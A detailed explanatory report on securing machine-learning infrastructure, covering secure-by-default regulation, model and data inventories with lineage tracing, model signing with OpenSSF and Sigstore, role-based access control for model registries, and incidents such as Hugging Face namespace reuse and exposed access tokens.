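In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published in April 2023 and expanded that October, CISA and partner agencies in the United States and other countries urge manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security. They say products should resist common attacks as shipped, at no extra charge, and warn customers when changing a setting will put them at greater risk. Companies are not required to follow this guidance.

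One of its suggestions fits Ray particularly well. Many products come with a "hardening guide", which lists the steps that make them safe. The agencies would prefer products to be safe from the start and come with a "loosening guide", which explains which protections a customer can remove and the risks of doing so. Ray's older documentation was a hardening guide. The documentation for 2.61 is closer to a loosening guide, because it explains how to turn off the login and warns that anyone who can reach an open cluster can run code on it.

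One practical reason to support the agencies' position is that Ray's developers can change a default once, while thousands of operators would each have to learn about the danger and fix it themselves. Operators can't isolate a component they don't know about, and Oligo says that industry experts it spoke to had not heard of the part of Ray that accepts jobs, let alone the dispute about it.

On the other hand, only the operator knows how a particular network is set up and who should be able to use the cluster. Ray's documentation assigns responsibility for security to "platform providers", which at the payments firm means the four platform engineers. A vendor between the developer and the operator can also do some of the work. For example, version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform isolates Ray clusters and adds a login by default. Anyscale did much the same for its own hosted customers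 years before the free version had a login, so it evidently thought a login was worth having when it was the operator.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIST's overlays

The European Union has made part of the manufacturer's responsibility a legal duty. Its Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Manufacturers must assess the risks of each product and, where the assessment shows that these requirements apply, supply the product with a secure-by-default configuration and protect it against unauthorised access, for instance through a login. They can agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product.

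The regulation came into force on 10 December 2024 but, as adopted, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities only from 11 September 2026. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties, including the secure-by-default requirement, apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements could then face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

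The duty depends on a risk assessment, so a manufacturer could revive a version of Anyscale's old argument and claim that its product needs no login because customers will run it only on a closed network. Regulators would have to decide whether customers really use the product that way. The record of exposed Ray servers would make that claim hard to defend for Ray.

Under the regulation, people who publish open-source software without making money from it do not have a manufacturer's duties. The regulation also creates a category called open-source software stewards, which covers organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not have to guarantee a secure-by-default product, and regulators cannot fine them.

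Anyscale handed Ray over to the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025. The foundation looks more like a steward than a manufacturer, so the secure-by-default duty would probably not apply to the free version of Ray. It would apply to a company that built Ray into a product and sold it in the EU, and that company would also have to check the open-source parts it used. The payments firm would probably have no duty under this law for its own cluster, because it does not supply Ray to anyone.

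In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has instead proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI systems. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and many companies follow it voluntarily. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed a series of overlays, which are selections from the catalogue adapted to particular kinds of system. They would cover generative AI, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. The payments firm's fraud model would come under predictive models.

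The concept paper invited comments on this plan but set no requirements. The catalogue already includes controls for identifying users and closing network ports that a system does not need, so an agency that applied them properly would not run an open Ray cluster. But the catalogue is mainly for organisations that run systems. An overlay based on it would direct platform engineers to turn on Ray's login, while the European law aims to have the seller turn it on before they receive the product.

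## What must an inventory of models and data record, and how is it verified?

The payments firm's engineers can secure a Ray cluster only if they know it exists, and the same is true of models and datasets. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande advise organisations to start by gathering information about their data, models and systems in one place, including the intended use of each.

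Such a record is most valuable when something goes wrong. Suppose the broker that sold the payments firm its list of suspicious merchants reports that someone tampered with the list. The firm needs to know quickly which of its models were trained on it, and whether those models are currently being used to make decisions about customers' payments.

### An entry for the fraud model

Suppose the firm trained version 14 of its fraud model on 9 October 2026. The table shows what the inventory might record about that version. The hashes are invented and shortened to eight characters; a full SHA-256 hash has 64.

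| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Name and version | fraud, version 14 |
| Owner | Fraud analytics team, with its lead data scientist as contact |
| Purpose | Scores card payments at checkout; not for decisions about credit |
| Model file | `fraud-14.safetensors`, hash `7d1ec403` |
| Source datasets | payments-q3, hash `a91f07be`; disputes-q3, hash `30c8e15d`; merchants-q3 (from the broker), hash `c2b794fa` |
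| Prepared dataset | fraud-train-31, hash `58e01b6c`, made with version 2.8 of the cleaning program |
| Test dataset | fraud-test-9, hash `e4420d9a` |
| Training code | Code version `4fa26b10`, run in container image `91d7f3c5` |
| Base model | card-base, a public model from Hugging Face, version `b61c88e2`, file hash `0d35a7f9` |
| Licence | Base model: Apache 2.0. Merchant list: internal use only |
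| Approval | Head of fraud analytics, 12 October 2026, after evaluation report 14 |
| Deployments | Checkout server, since 14 October 2026 |

The model file's hash identifies the exact file the entry describes, since different files can have the same name. The entry also needs the code version because the safetensors file holds only the weights.

The entry lists the source datasets separately from the prepared one because the cleaning program could also introduce a problem. CoSAI warns that a compromised Python package could silently change training data. It also wants organisations to keep the same records for test data. Grzelak and colleagues add that data tools built in-house often lack strong security, so the inventory should include them. They also recommend recording how much the organisation trusts each dataset. For example, the firm might trust its own payment records more than a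 broker's list.

### Tracing an altered dataset

The lineage of several models forms a graph in which each arrow points from an input to something the firm made or deployed using it. Some names appear twice to keep the arrows from crossing.

```
payments-q3 ──┐
disputes-q3 ──┼──> fraud-train-31 ──┐
merchants-q3 ─┘                     ├──> fraud 14 ──┬──> checkout server
card-base ──────────────────────────┘               └──> fraud-mini 3 ──> card terminals

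payments-q3 ──┐
disputes-q3 ──┴──> refund-train-8 ──> refund 5 ──> refund desk

payments-q2 ──┐
disputes-q2 ──┼──> fraud-train-30 ──┐
merchants-q2 ─┘                     ├──> fraud 13 (retired)
card-base ──────────────────────────┘
```

To find the live models that used the altered merchant list, the firm starts at merchants-q3 and follows every arrow forward. It finds two models that need attention. The first path leads through fraud-train-31 and fraud 14 to the checkout server. The second continues from fraud 14 to fraud-mini 3, a smaller model for card terminals that the firm trained to imitate fraud 14's scores.

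A search for models that list merchants-q3 among their datasets would find only fraud 14. It would miss fraud-mini 3, which was derived from fraud 14 but not trained on the merchant list itself. The inventory therefore has to record which models came from other models, and the search has to follow those links to the end.

The refund model did not use the list, so it can keep running. Fraud 13 used the previous quarter's list, so it could replace fraud 14 if the broker can confirm that the earlier list was not also altered.

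Comparing the hash recorded by the training job with the hash of the broker's original can also help show whether Fraud 14 was affected. If somebody altered the list in the firm's own storage on 20 October, the job had already read the good version, so the hashes will match and Fraud 14 is unaffected. If the hashes differ, the job read a different file, and the firm should assume it was the altered one until it learns otherwise. This comparison works well for a file with a known original, but less well for web pages, which often change for innocent reasons.

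### How models escape the inventory

People forget to fill in forms, so the firm's automated jobs should write most of each entry. The ingest job can record the hash of every dataset it stores, the train job can record what it read and which code it ran, and the deploy job can add the server it deployed to. Other tools can fill some of the gaps. The table lists what these tools record, based on Curry and Beanish's description of Google Cloud, and its last column lists the gaps likely to remain.

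| Tool | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry | Versions, test scores and deployments | Models that nobody registered |
| Data catalogue | Datasets it finds across the organisation, with labels for owner and sensitivity | Copies on laptops or with outside suppliers |
| Cloud asset discovery | Storage, machines and services in the cloud account | The purpose of a file, and anything outside the account |
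| Software registry | Packages and container images | Software that somebody installed by hand |

Cloud discovery might list a virtual machine and a storage folder without showing that the machine is running an old fraud model copied from the folder. Google's Cloud Asset Inventory also keeps at most 35 days of history. If the broker called in early December, it would no longer cover the training run on 9 October, so the firm needs to keep its own long-term record.

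A model can be missing from the registry for ordinary reasons. A data scientist may train one in a notebook and copy it straight to a server, or a supplier may include one in a product without mentioning it. A program may also download a model by name each time it starts, bypassing the job that registers models.

The firm can look for unregistered models by comparing the servers that are running with the deployments in the registry and investigating each difference. It can also make the registry the only route into production. AWS's *Model inventory management*, a page that Amazon now keeps for historical reference, describes a distributed arrangement, in which each business unit registers models in its own account, and a central one. In the central arrangement, all automatically produced models go into a shared account, and the production account deploys a numbered version from there. This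 makes it easier to answer questions about the whole firm, but the registry will still lack any model that someone deploys by another route.

### Model inventories in banking

US bank regulators asked for model inventories years before the current guidance on AI security. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance in April 2011 on model risk, which is the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

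The FDIC (2024) guidelines called for each bank to put someone in charge of an inventory of all its models, including those in development and those recently retired. Each entry was to record the model's purpose, restrictions on its use, the sources of its inputs, any other models it relied on, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned checks. Internal auditors were to assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete. The guidelines did not mention a hash, probably because regulators were thinking more about faulty models than about attackers swapping files.

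On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced that guidance with a shorter text, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies now describe a comprehensive inventory as "common industry practice" instead of saying banks should keep one. They no longer list the details to record and ask only for enough information to understand the risks.

The new text also leaves out recently retired models. A firm that followed it literally might delete the entry for fraud 13, which it would need when deciding whether to bring that model back. Keeping entries for retired models takes little effort and seems worthwhile even if no regulator asks for it.

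Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so it would apply to a large bank's fraud model but not to its chatbot. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

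The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out principles for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and covers models bought from suppliers as well as those a bank builds. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the first principle includes a comprehensive inventory that helps to show how models depend on one another. The regulator had updated *SS1/23* by August 2026, according to a notice in its online rulebook.

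### Bills of materials

An inventory inside one firm can use any layout, but a record shared between organisations needs a format that everyone's software can read. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The two main formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also have fields for machine learning. SPDX 3.0 added an AI profile, which is a set of fields for models, and a separate profile for datasets.

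| Part of the fraud model's entry | In SPDX 3.0 | In CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| The model | An `AIPackage` | A component of type `machine-learning-model` |
| A dataset | A `DatasetPackage` | A component of type `data` |
| The link between them | A `trainedOn` relationship | A list of datasets in the model card |

A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. If the supplier of card-base provided a bill in either format, the payments firm could import it into the inventory and extend its lineage graph back to the data behind the base model.

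Many bills would leave most of that part of the graph blank. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 software-generated bills for models on Hugging Face. The files had a valid structure and consistently contained the fields that CycloneDX requires, but were only moderately complete overall. The model card was the weakest part, with information about intended use, limitations, safety risks and environmental impact often missing or thin.

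A bill can therefore pass a format check while leaving out much of what a buyer needs to know. The researchers measured whether fields were present, not whether their contents were useful or true, so the real quality may be lower. But these bills were generated automatically for public models. A firm that fills in bills from its own training jobs has information that an outside program cannot find, and could produce considerably better ones.

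### Why a name does not identify a model

The fraud model's entry records the name, version and hash of card-base. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed what can happen when organisations record only a model's name.

A Hugging Face model's full name combines the name of the account that published it with the model's own name, as in `cardlab/card-base`. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register the account name and publish a different model under the old full name. Programs that request `cardlab/card-base` will then download the new owner's model.

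The danger is harder to notice when a model has moved to a new owner. Suppose another company buys Cardlab and moves card-base to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so customers' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the buyer then deletes the Cardlab account and a stranger registers the name and uploads a model called card-base, the redirect stops and customers' programs download the stranger's model without interruption. After a plain deletion, requests fail until somebody takes the name, which at least warns users.

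Unit 42 found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Its researchers registered one that Vertex AI still offered for deployment, uploaded a model containing their own code, and gained access to the container that ran it. In Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed their code after each demonstration.

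Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking those models from being deployed. This protects people who deploy through Vertex AI, but not programs that download the models directly.

Unit 42 mainly recommends pinning the version, which means requesting one exact version of a model instead of the latest. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a system that gives every saved version an identifier computed from its contents and history. In the transformers library, a programmer pins a model by adding this identifier to the line of code that loads it. A stranger who takes over the account can copy the model's name but cannot realistically produce different files with the same identifier, so the request would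 fail instead of returning the stranger's model.

The firm can also check the file's SHA-256 hash after downloading it. This check runs on the firm's own machine, so it does not rely on Hugging Face to return the right version. Unit 42 also advises organisations to scan any model they use in production and then keep their own copy. Without its own copy, the firm could be unable to rebuild its fraud model if the account were deleted, even though pinning had kept the model safe.

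Pinned names are useful only if the firm knows where its code refers to models. Unit 42 found references in default settings, example notebooks and documentation as well as in the main code. Searching the firm's code for these references could also reveal models missing from the inventory.

### Signing a model, step by step

A hash can reveal that a file has changed, but an attacker who can edit both the file and the inventory can replace the hash too. Signing the inventory record makes this harder. The signer computes the signature with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker who edits the record without the private key cannot produce a new valid signature.

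In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security tools for open-source software, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (18 November 2025) recommends it and explains how to use it.

1. The signing program computes a hash for every file in the release. Here these are the weights, a settings file and the model card.
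2. It lists the three file names and their hashes in a manifest, and puts the manifest into a standard form so that the same contents always produce the same bytes.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key. The signature covers all three files because changing any of them would change a hash in the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, with information about who signed, such as a certificate that links the public key to the train job's identity. The model's own files stay as they were.
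5. Before using the model, a checking program verifies the signature and confirms that the signer is one the firm accepts. It then computes the hashes again from the files on disk. If any hash differs from the manifest, it rejects the model.

One signature for the whole release is safer than one for each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from version 14 with the settings from version 13, and every signature would still be valid. A complete manifest also lets the checker reject files that do not belong, such as a Python file added beside the weights. The checker would also detect an altered chat template in a GGUF file, because the file's hash would change.

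Large models can take a long time to hash, so CoSAI suggests hashing several files at once and splitting the largest into parts. A user who needs only the safetensors version of a model can check those files without downloading the pickle version.

The specification supports several kinds of key. A company can keep a long-lived private key, but a thief who copies it can sign malicious models in the company's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk with certificates that expire soon after signing. The training job proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate and signs the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still check the signature after the certificate has expired. A company can also run its own Sigstore service instead of using the public one.

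### When to sign and when to check

CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. If the payments firm's register job signed the model, it could sign a file that somebody had changed after training. The train job should therefore sign the model as soon as training finishes. CoSAI also sees value in a second signature at publication, which would show that the model went through the approved release process.

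Training jobs should also sign their checkpoints and verify them before loading them again, as CoSAI recommends. This could have exposed checkpoints altered in storage, as in the ByteDance attack, if the intern could not sign files as the training job.

*Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw that Unit 42 found in 2026 in two versions of Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. These versions could send a model to someone else's storage because they did not check who owned the storage. Google's service read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, and in Unit 42's test, an automatic program replaced the model in about 1.4 seconds. The registry then held the attacker's model under the victim's name, and the attacker's code ran when the victim deployed it. Google finished fixing the flaw on 15 April 2026.

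In a case like this, it matters where the inventory's hash was computed. If the registry had computed it after receiving the file, the inventory would have contained the hash of the attacker's model, and every later check would have passed. A hash computed on the training machine before the upload would not have matched the attacker's model.

CoSAI recommends checking a model's signature as close as possible to the moment of use, ideally just before a program loads the model into memory. OpenSSF also advises checking when someone uploads a model to a hub or uses it as the basis for another model. Following that advice, the payments firm would need to check the signature on card-base before training fraud 14, and the one on fraud 14 before training fraud-mini 3.

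Some storage services compare hashes when files arrive, but not always with a hash that can reveal deliberate tampering. Curry and Beanish note that Google Cloud Storage customers can supply an MD5 or CRC32C value for this check. CRC32C detects accidental damage well, but an attacker can easily make a different file with the same value. MD5 also has known weaknesses, so the firm should rely on SHA-256 for security.

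### Refusing unsigned models at deployment

A signature protects the firm only if some control blocks models without a valid one from running. Google's Binary Authorization does this for container images on its Kubernetes service. According to Curry and Beanish, a customer can set it to allow only images that a trusted authority has signed and that a scan has found free of known critical flaws.

The payments firm's deploy job puts the fraud model inside the container image, so a signature on the image also covers the model. Many other systems download the model from storage when the server starts, so the image's signature covers the serving software but not the weights. The server then has to check the model's own signature before loading it.

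The rule for accepting models has to name the accepted signers, because anyone can create a key and use it to produce a valid signature. Users of OpenSSF's tool supply the signer's expected identity when checking a Sigstore signature. CoSAI suggests that an organisation can add other conditions, such as refusing all pickle files.

The rule should also require the checker to compare the model's hash with that of the version the inventory lists as currently approved for that server. An attacker who knew Fraud 13's weaknesses could try to put it back into service. Its signature is still valid because the firm once released it, and only the inventory shows that the firm has since retired it.

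These checks make deployment tampering harder, because a change to the model file after signing would stop the release. But if the deploy job performs the check, an attacker who takes over that job can skip it. It is better to run the check in a separate part of Kubernetes that the deploy job cannot change. Even then, the check would not detect changes an attacker makes in the server's memory after the model has loaded.

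A signature on the model files also doesn't protect the rest of the inventory entry. Somebody could remove merchants-q3 from the fraud model's list of datasets without touching the model itself, which would hide the model from the search after the broker's call. CoSAI proposes also signing claims about a model's history, such as which data and process produced it. Each arrow in the lineage graph could then have its own signed claim. CoSAI places this at a more advanced stage of adoption than signing the files, and OpenSSF's tool did not yet support it when the paper came out.

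### Adoption so far

NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OpenSSF signature. HiddenLayer says that Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing datasets and models, is adopting the standard too.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package that creates and checks the signatures, came out on 10 October with the label "Alpha", which normally means that its developers do not yet consider it finished.

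The evidence about NVIDIA comes from a paper that one of its employees helped edit, but anyone can verify it by looking for signatures in the catalogue. Finding out how many customers check them is much harder. CoSAI claims that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is true only for customers who check the signature and know whose it should be. A distributor could remove the signature, and a customer who also accepts unsigned models would probably not notice.

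### Signed models can still be harmful

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved certain files and that nobody has changed them since. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that producers still have to test their models.

If the broker's list was already altered when the payments firm trained fraud 14, the train job would still have signed the resulting model, and the model would have passed every check at deployment. The signature would help the firm prove later which model was running, but it would not have revealed the alteration beforehand.

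The same problem affects ordinary software. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, intruders added their code to an update before the company signed it. Customers who checked the signature found it valid, because SolarWinds had signed the update.

Malicious publishers can also sign their files. The account that published the credential-stealing copy of Llama in November 2026 could have signed every file in the repository. The signatures would have correctly identified the signing key, and they might have reassured users who had no rule about which signers to trust.

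## Who should be able to read, change and release models and data?

A signature on a model gives little assurance if too many people can produce it. At the payments firm, any of the 40 identities that share the cloud role can impersonate the training job to sign a model, overwrite the fraud model in production, or edit the inventory entry that would reveal the change.

Least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs, would remove most of this danger. It is harder to apply than it sounds, because permission to edit a training script or write to a storage folder can give an identity control over a model without appearing to.

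### Users, roles and permissions

David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised role-based access control in 1992. According to NIST, it became a US standard in 2004 and was revised in 2012. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) formally defines its parts.

A permission is approval to carry out an operation on an object, such as writing to the production folder. A role is a job function, such as reviewer. Two relations connect users to permissions:

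```
UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES
PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES
```

The user assignment (UA) is a set of pairs that each give one user one role, and the permission assignment (PA) is a set of pairs that each give one role one permission. A user can have several roles, and several users can share a role, but users get permissions only through their roles. If a data scientist becomes a reviewer, the firm replaces one pair in UA instead of changing the settings of every folder that person used.

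A session is a period of work in which a user activates some or all of their roles. The permissions available in a session *s* are those of the active roles, added together:

```
available(s) = ⋃ permissions(r), for every role r active in s
```

A platform engineer might have an operator role for restarting jobs and an administrator role for changing other people's roles. On most days the engineer needs only the operator role. If activating the administrator role requires a fresh login, a malicious file that takes over an operator session can restart jobs but cannot change anyone's permissions.

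The model also includes constraints for separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive action so that no identity can complete it alone. Each constraint consists of a set of roles and a number *n*. Under a static constraint, no user can have *n* or more of the roles. For example, an organisation might prohibit anyone from having three of the four roles involved in purchasing. Under a dynamic constraint, a user can have all the roles but cannot activate *n* or more of them in the same session.

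A dynamic constraint suits the engineer's two roles but would not stop people from approving their own models. Someone could submit a model as its developer, log out, and log back in as a reviewer to approve it. A static constraint prevents this, but it also bars reviewers from building models.

A more convenient rule would let reviewers build models but not approve their own. To enforce it, the software has to record who made each model, and constraints on sets of roles don't do that. In 2001, Ferraiolo and colleagues knew of no commercial product with the advanced constraints this rule needs. Many code-review tools now have a similar rule for code changes.

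Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being for simplicity, but say the definition could extend to machines and "intelligent autonomous agents". The payments firm needs that extension immediately because six of its identities are jobs rather than people. Each job should have its own service account and role.

### Roles and attribute-based rules

The main alternative, attribute-based access control, checks each request against rules about the person, the object, the operation and sometimes the circumstances. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it this way for US federal agencies. A rule might let members of the fraud team read datasets labelled "fraud", but only from a company laptop during working hours.

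Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, compare how many roles or rules an organisation might need to control access. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. In the worst case, an organisation that used only roles would need 1,024 roles, and one that used only rules could need 1,024 rules. If four of the attributes rarely change and six change often, an organisation can build roles from the four and rules from the six. It then needs at most 2⁴ (16) roles and 2⁶ (64) rules.

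Roles take longer to design than attribute rules but are easier to check. To find out what one employee can do under a large set of attribute rules, an auditor may have to run them all in the order the system applies them. Kuhn and colleagues favour a combination in which the role sets the maximum permissions and the rules can only remove some of them, so an employee has only the permissions that both allow.

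This combination would suit the payments firm. The firm needs to know quickly who can replace the fraud model, and with fewer than a dozen roles it can look that up in a table. It can then add a few rules, such as one that stops people from reading customer records on their own laptops.

### The payments firm's new roles

The head of fraud analytics and four senior data scientists become reviewers, and a static constraint prevents them from also being modellers. The other 25 data scientists are modellers, who can write only to a development area. The training job runs their code and saves the result as a candidate. Two reviewers must sign approvals that include the candidate's hash before the deploy job copies it to production.

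In the table, "release record" means the registry entry, the evaluation report and the approvals.

| Role | Who has it | Datasets | Development area | Candidate models | Release record | Production model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modeller | 25 people | Read | Read, write | No | Read | No |
| Reviewer | 5 people | No | Read | No | Read, approve | No |
| Ingest | 1 job | Write | No | No | No | No |
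| Train | 1 job | Read | Read | Write | No | No |
| Evaluate | 1 job | Read | No | Read | Add report | No |
| Register | 1 job | No | No | Hash only | Create entry | No |
| Deploy | 1 job | No | No | Read | Read | Write |
| Serve | 1 job | No | No | No | No | Read |
| Administrator | 4 engineers | No | No | No | No | No |

The engineers' row is misleading because, although they have no direct access to models or data, they can change the roles. Any of them could assign themselves the deploy role, replace the fraud model and then remove themselves from the role. The next table therefore includes them.

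| Action that one identity could complete alone | With the shared role | With the new roles |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the production model | 40 | 5: the deploy job and 4 engineers |
| Copy its weights | 40 | 8: the train, evaluate, deploy and serve jobs, and 4 engineers |
| Change the stored datasets | 40 | 5: the ingest job and 4 engineers |

The firm can reduce these numbers further by requiring a second engineer to approve any change to the roles or to the jobs' programs. Nobody could then complete any of the three actions alone by making such a change. However, an urgent repair at night might have to wait for a second engineer to wake up. A common compromise is an emergency account that alerts everyone when somebody uses it.

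Reading is harder to restrict than writing, because several jobs need the weights to work. Someone who took over the serve job could no longer replace the stored fraud model or alter the training data, but they could still copy the model and falsify its answers while they controlled the server.

The second table also leaves out what the modellers can do through their code. The train job runs that code with its own permissions, so a modeller could write a script that copies the finished weights elsewhere or saves a doctored candidate. Counting the 25 modellers would raise the number of people who could copy the model from 8 to 33. If a colleague has to review the code before the train job runs it, a modeller can't do either alone unless the reviewer misses the harmful code.

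Even then, a modeller who can read the datasets and the training code could train a very similar model in the development area. So hiding the production weights from modellers achieves less than the fall from 40 to 8 suggests. Preventing them from replacing the production model is a clearer gain, because a copy in the development area doesn't affect customers.

### Who can delete a model in four real registries?

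A firm can enforce a matrix like this only if its registry has a separate permission for each action in it. Snowflake, a cloud database company, lets customers grant three privileges on each model.

| Privilege | Get predictions | Read the model files | Manage versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAGE | Yes | No | No |
| READ | Yes | Yes | No |
| OWNERSHIP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

USAGE is particularly helpful because it lets people use a model without letting them copy it. The payments firm could let its reviewers try a candidate model on payments they choose without giving them the weights.

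Snowflake offers several ways to release a model, and the simplest leaves the decision to the model's owner. Production programs use the model's default version. A model always has a default, so the first version added goes live before anyone has approved it. To prevent this, Snowflake suggests starting with a dummy version that only produces an error.

For firms where someone other than the owner approves releases, Snowflake describes copying approved versions into a separate production area with its own permissions. Its example creates a role for this job by combining the development owner's role with the production role. Anyone with the combined role can alter models in both areas, which defeats much of the purpose of separating them. A firm could create a narrower role because, according to the same documentation, the person copying the model needs only the READ privilege in the development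 area.

Cloudera is another data platform. According to its *Role-based authorization* page, ordinary users with the MLUser role can view, create, change and delete registered models, just as administrators can. But Cloudera's *Model access control* explains that a new model belongs to the user who registered it, and that only the owner and administrators can see it unless the owner makes it public. So ordinary users can probably delete only their own models. That is still a problem if a data scientist registered the firm's production model, because they could then delete it. According to Cloudera, MLUsers cannot delete the registry itself or decide who has access to it.

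GitLab's *Model registry* instead sets a threshold, requiring at least the Reporter role to change or delete models and their versions. This threshold is low, as Reporter is third from the bottom of the seven roles in GitLab's *Roles and permissions*. Reporters can normally read a project's code but not change it, so an organisation might give the role to a colleague who only needs to follow the work. That colleague could then delete a model but not change the code that uses it.

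The OpenShift AI registry has the least detailed permissions of the four. Red Hat's *Managing model registry permissions* describes a single grant that lets its holder register, edit, deploy and delete any model in a registry. An administrator can give this grant to one person, to every service account in a project, or to everyone who can log in to the cluster.

The payments firm could use any of these products, but it would have to make up for the differences.

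| Registry | Who can change or delete a model | What the payments firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | The role that owns the model | Keep production models in a separate area with a different owner |
| Cloudera | The model's owner and administrators | Let only the register job register models for production |
| GitLab | Anyone with the Reporter role or a higher one | Keep production models in a project where modellers have a lower role |
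| OpenShift AI | Anyone with access to the registry | Run a second registry for production |

### A storage link that was valid until 2051

Roles do not restrict access if somebody creates a way around them. In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models from the company's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone who has it access without a login.

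Microsoft researchers meant to share a few models, but their access token covered the entire storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held passwords, secret keys, more than 30,000 internal messages and backups of two employees' computers. The token let visitors change and delete files as well as read them. Because the models were in a pickle-based format, an attacker could have added malicious code to them, and people would have downloaded it from Microsoft's published link.

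The token expired in October 2021, and the next day someone extended it to 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, nearly three years after it first appeared. Microsoft (2023) found that the link had exposed no customer data, and neither company reported any misuse.

Microsoft denies any flaw in Azure Storage or SAS tokens and blames the way an employee used one, but Wiz argues that this type of token is unsafe for sharing files outside an organisation. The user's computer creates the token, so Azure keeps no record of it, and the account still looks private to an administrator who inspects it. To cancel one token, administrators have to replace the key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key.

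Wiz has the better argument here, because an organisation cannot review permissions it cannot list. But Azure has safer kinds of SAS token. Administrators can link one kind to a policy stored on the server and cancel it there. Another kind lasts at most seven days and records who created it.

Microsoft's own scanner had found the link before Wiz did, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the result as a false alarm. The company says it has fixed the cause. It also extended its scanning of public code on GitHub to cover any SAS token that grants too much access or lasts too long. Microsoft recommends that tokens last an hour or less.

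### Hugging Face tokens in public code

Programmers who use Hugging Face sometimes leave their access tokens in code that they publish. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports that the security firm Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023 and found 1,681 tokens that still worked.

The tokens belonged to users with access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of these tokens, 655 gave write access, 77 of them to an organisation's account. The organisations most at risk were therefore far fewer than 723, but included the publishers of Llama, Bloom and Pythia, language models with millions of downloads. To demonstrate the access, Lasso created a model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account.

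Lasso could also have altered 14 popular datasets and copied more than ten thousand private models. One kind of leak therefore exposed organisations to data poisoning, source tampering and model theft. Many of the tokens were probably needed only to download models. If so, read-only tokens would have limited the damage to theft.

Many of the organisations cancelled their tokens the day Lasso told them. Lasso also found that an older kind of token, which Hugging Face had officially retired, could still read private models. Hugging Face's Python library refused these tokens, but its servers accepted them, so Lanyado changed the library's login function and downloaded a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face then blocked the old tokens on its servers, where users cannot change the check.

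### Default roles with too much access

A cloud provider can also undermine carefully limited roles by automatically creating a broad one. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) describes such default roles in several Amazon services. The quick setup for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, created a role that could read and write every storage bucket (a top-level folder) in the customer's account. The default roles for two data-processing services, Glue and EMR, also gave full access to storage.

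Write access to Amazon storage can let someone do more than change stored files. Other Amazon services keep scripts and templates there and later run them, sometimes with an administrator's permissions. Someone who can alter those files can make the service run their own commands, and may end up controlling the whole account.

In a demonstration by Aqua, SageMaker loaded a malicious Hugging Face model, and a script in the model's repository ran and inserted code into files that belonged to Glue. Turning off `trust_remote_code` did not prevent this, because that option controls the transformers library, while SageMaker ran the script itself. With a role limited to one bucket, the script would still have run but could not have reached Glue's files.

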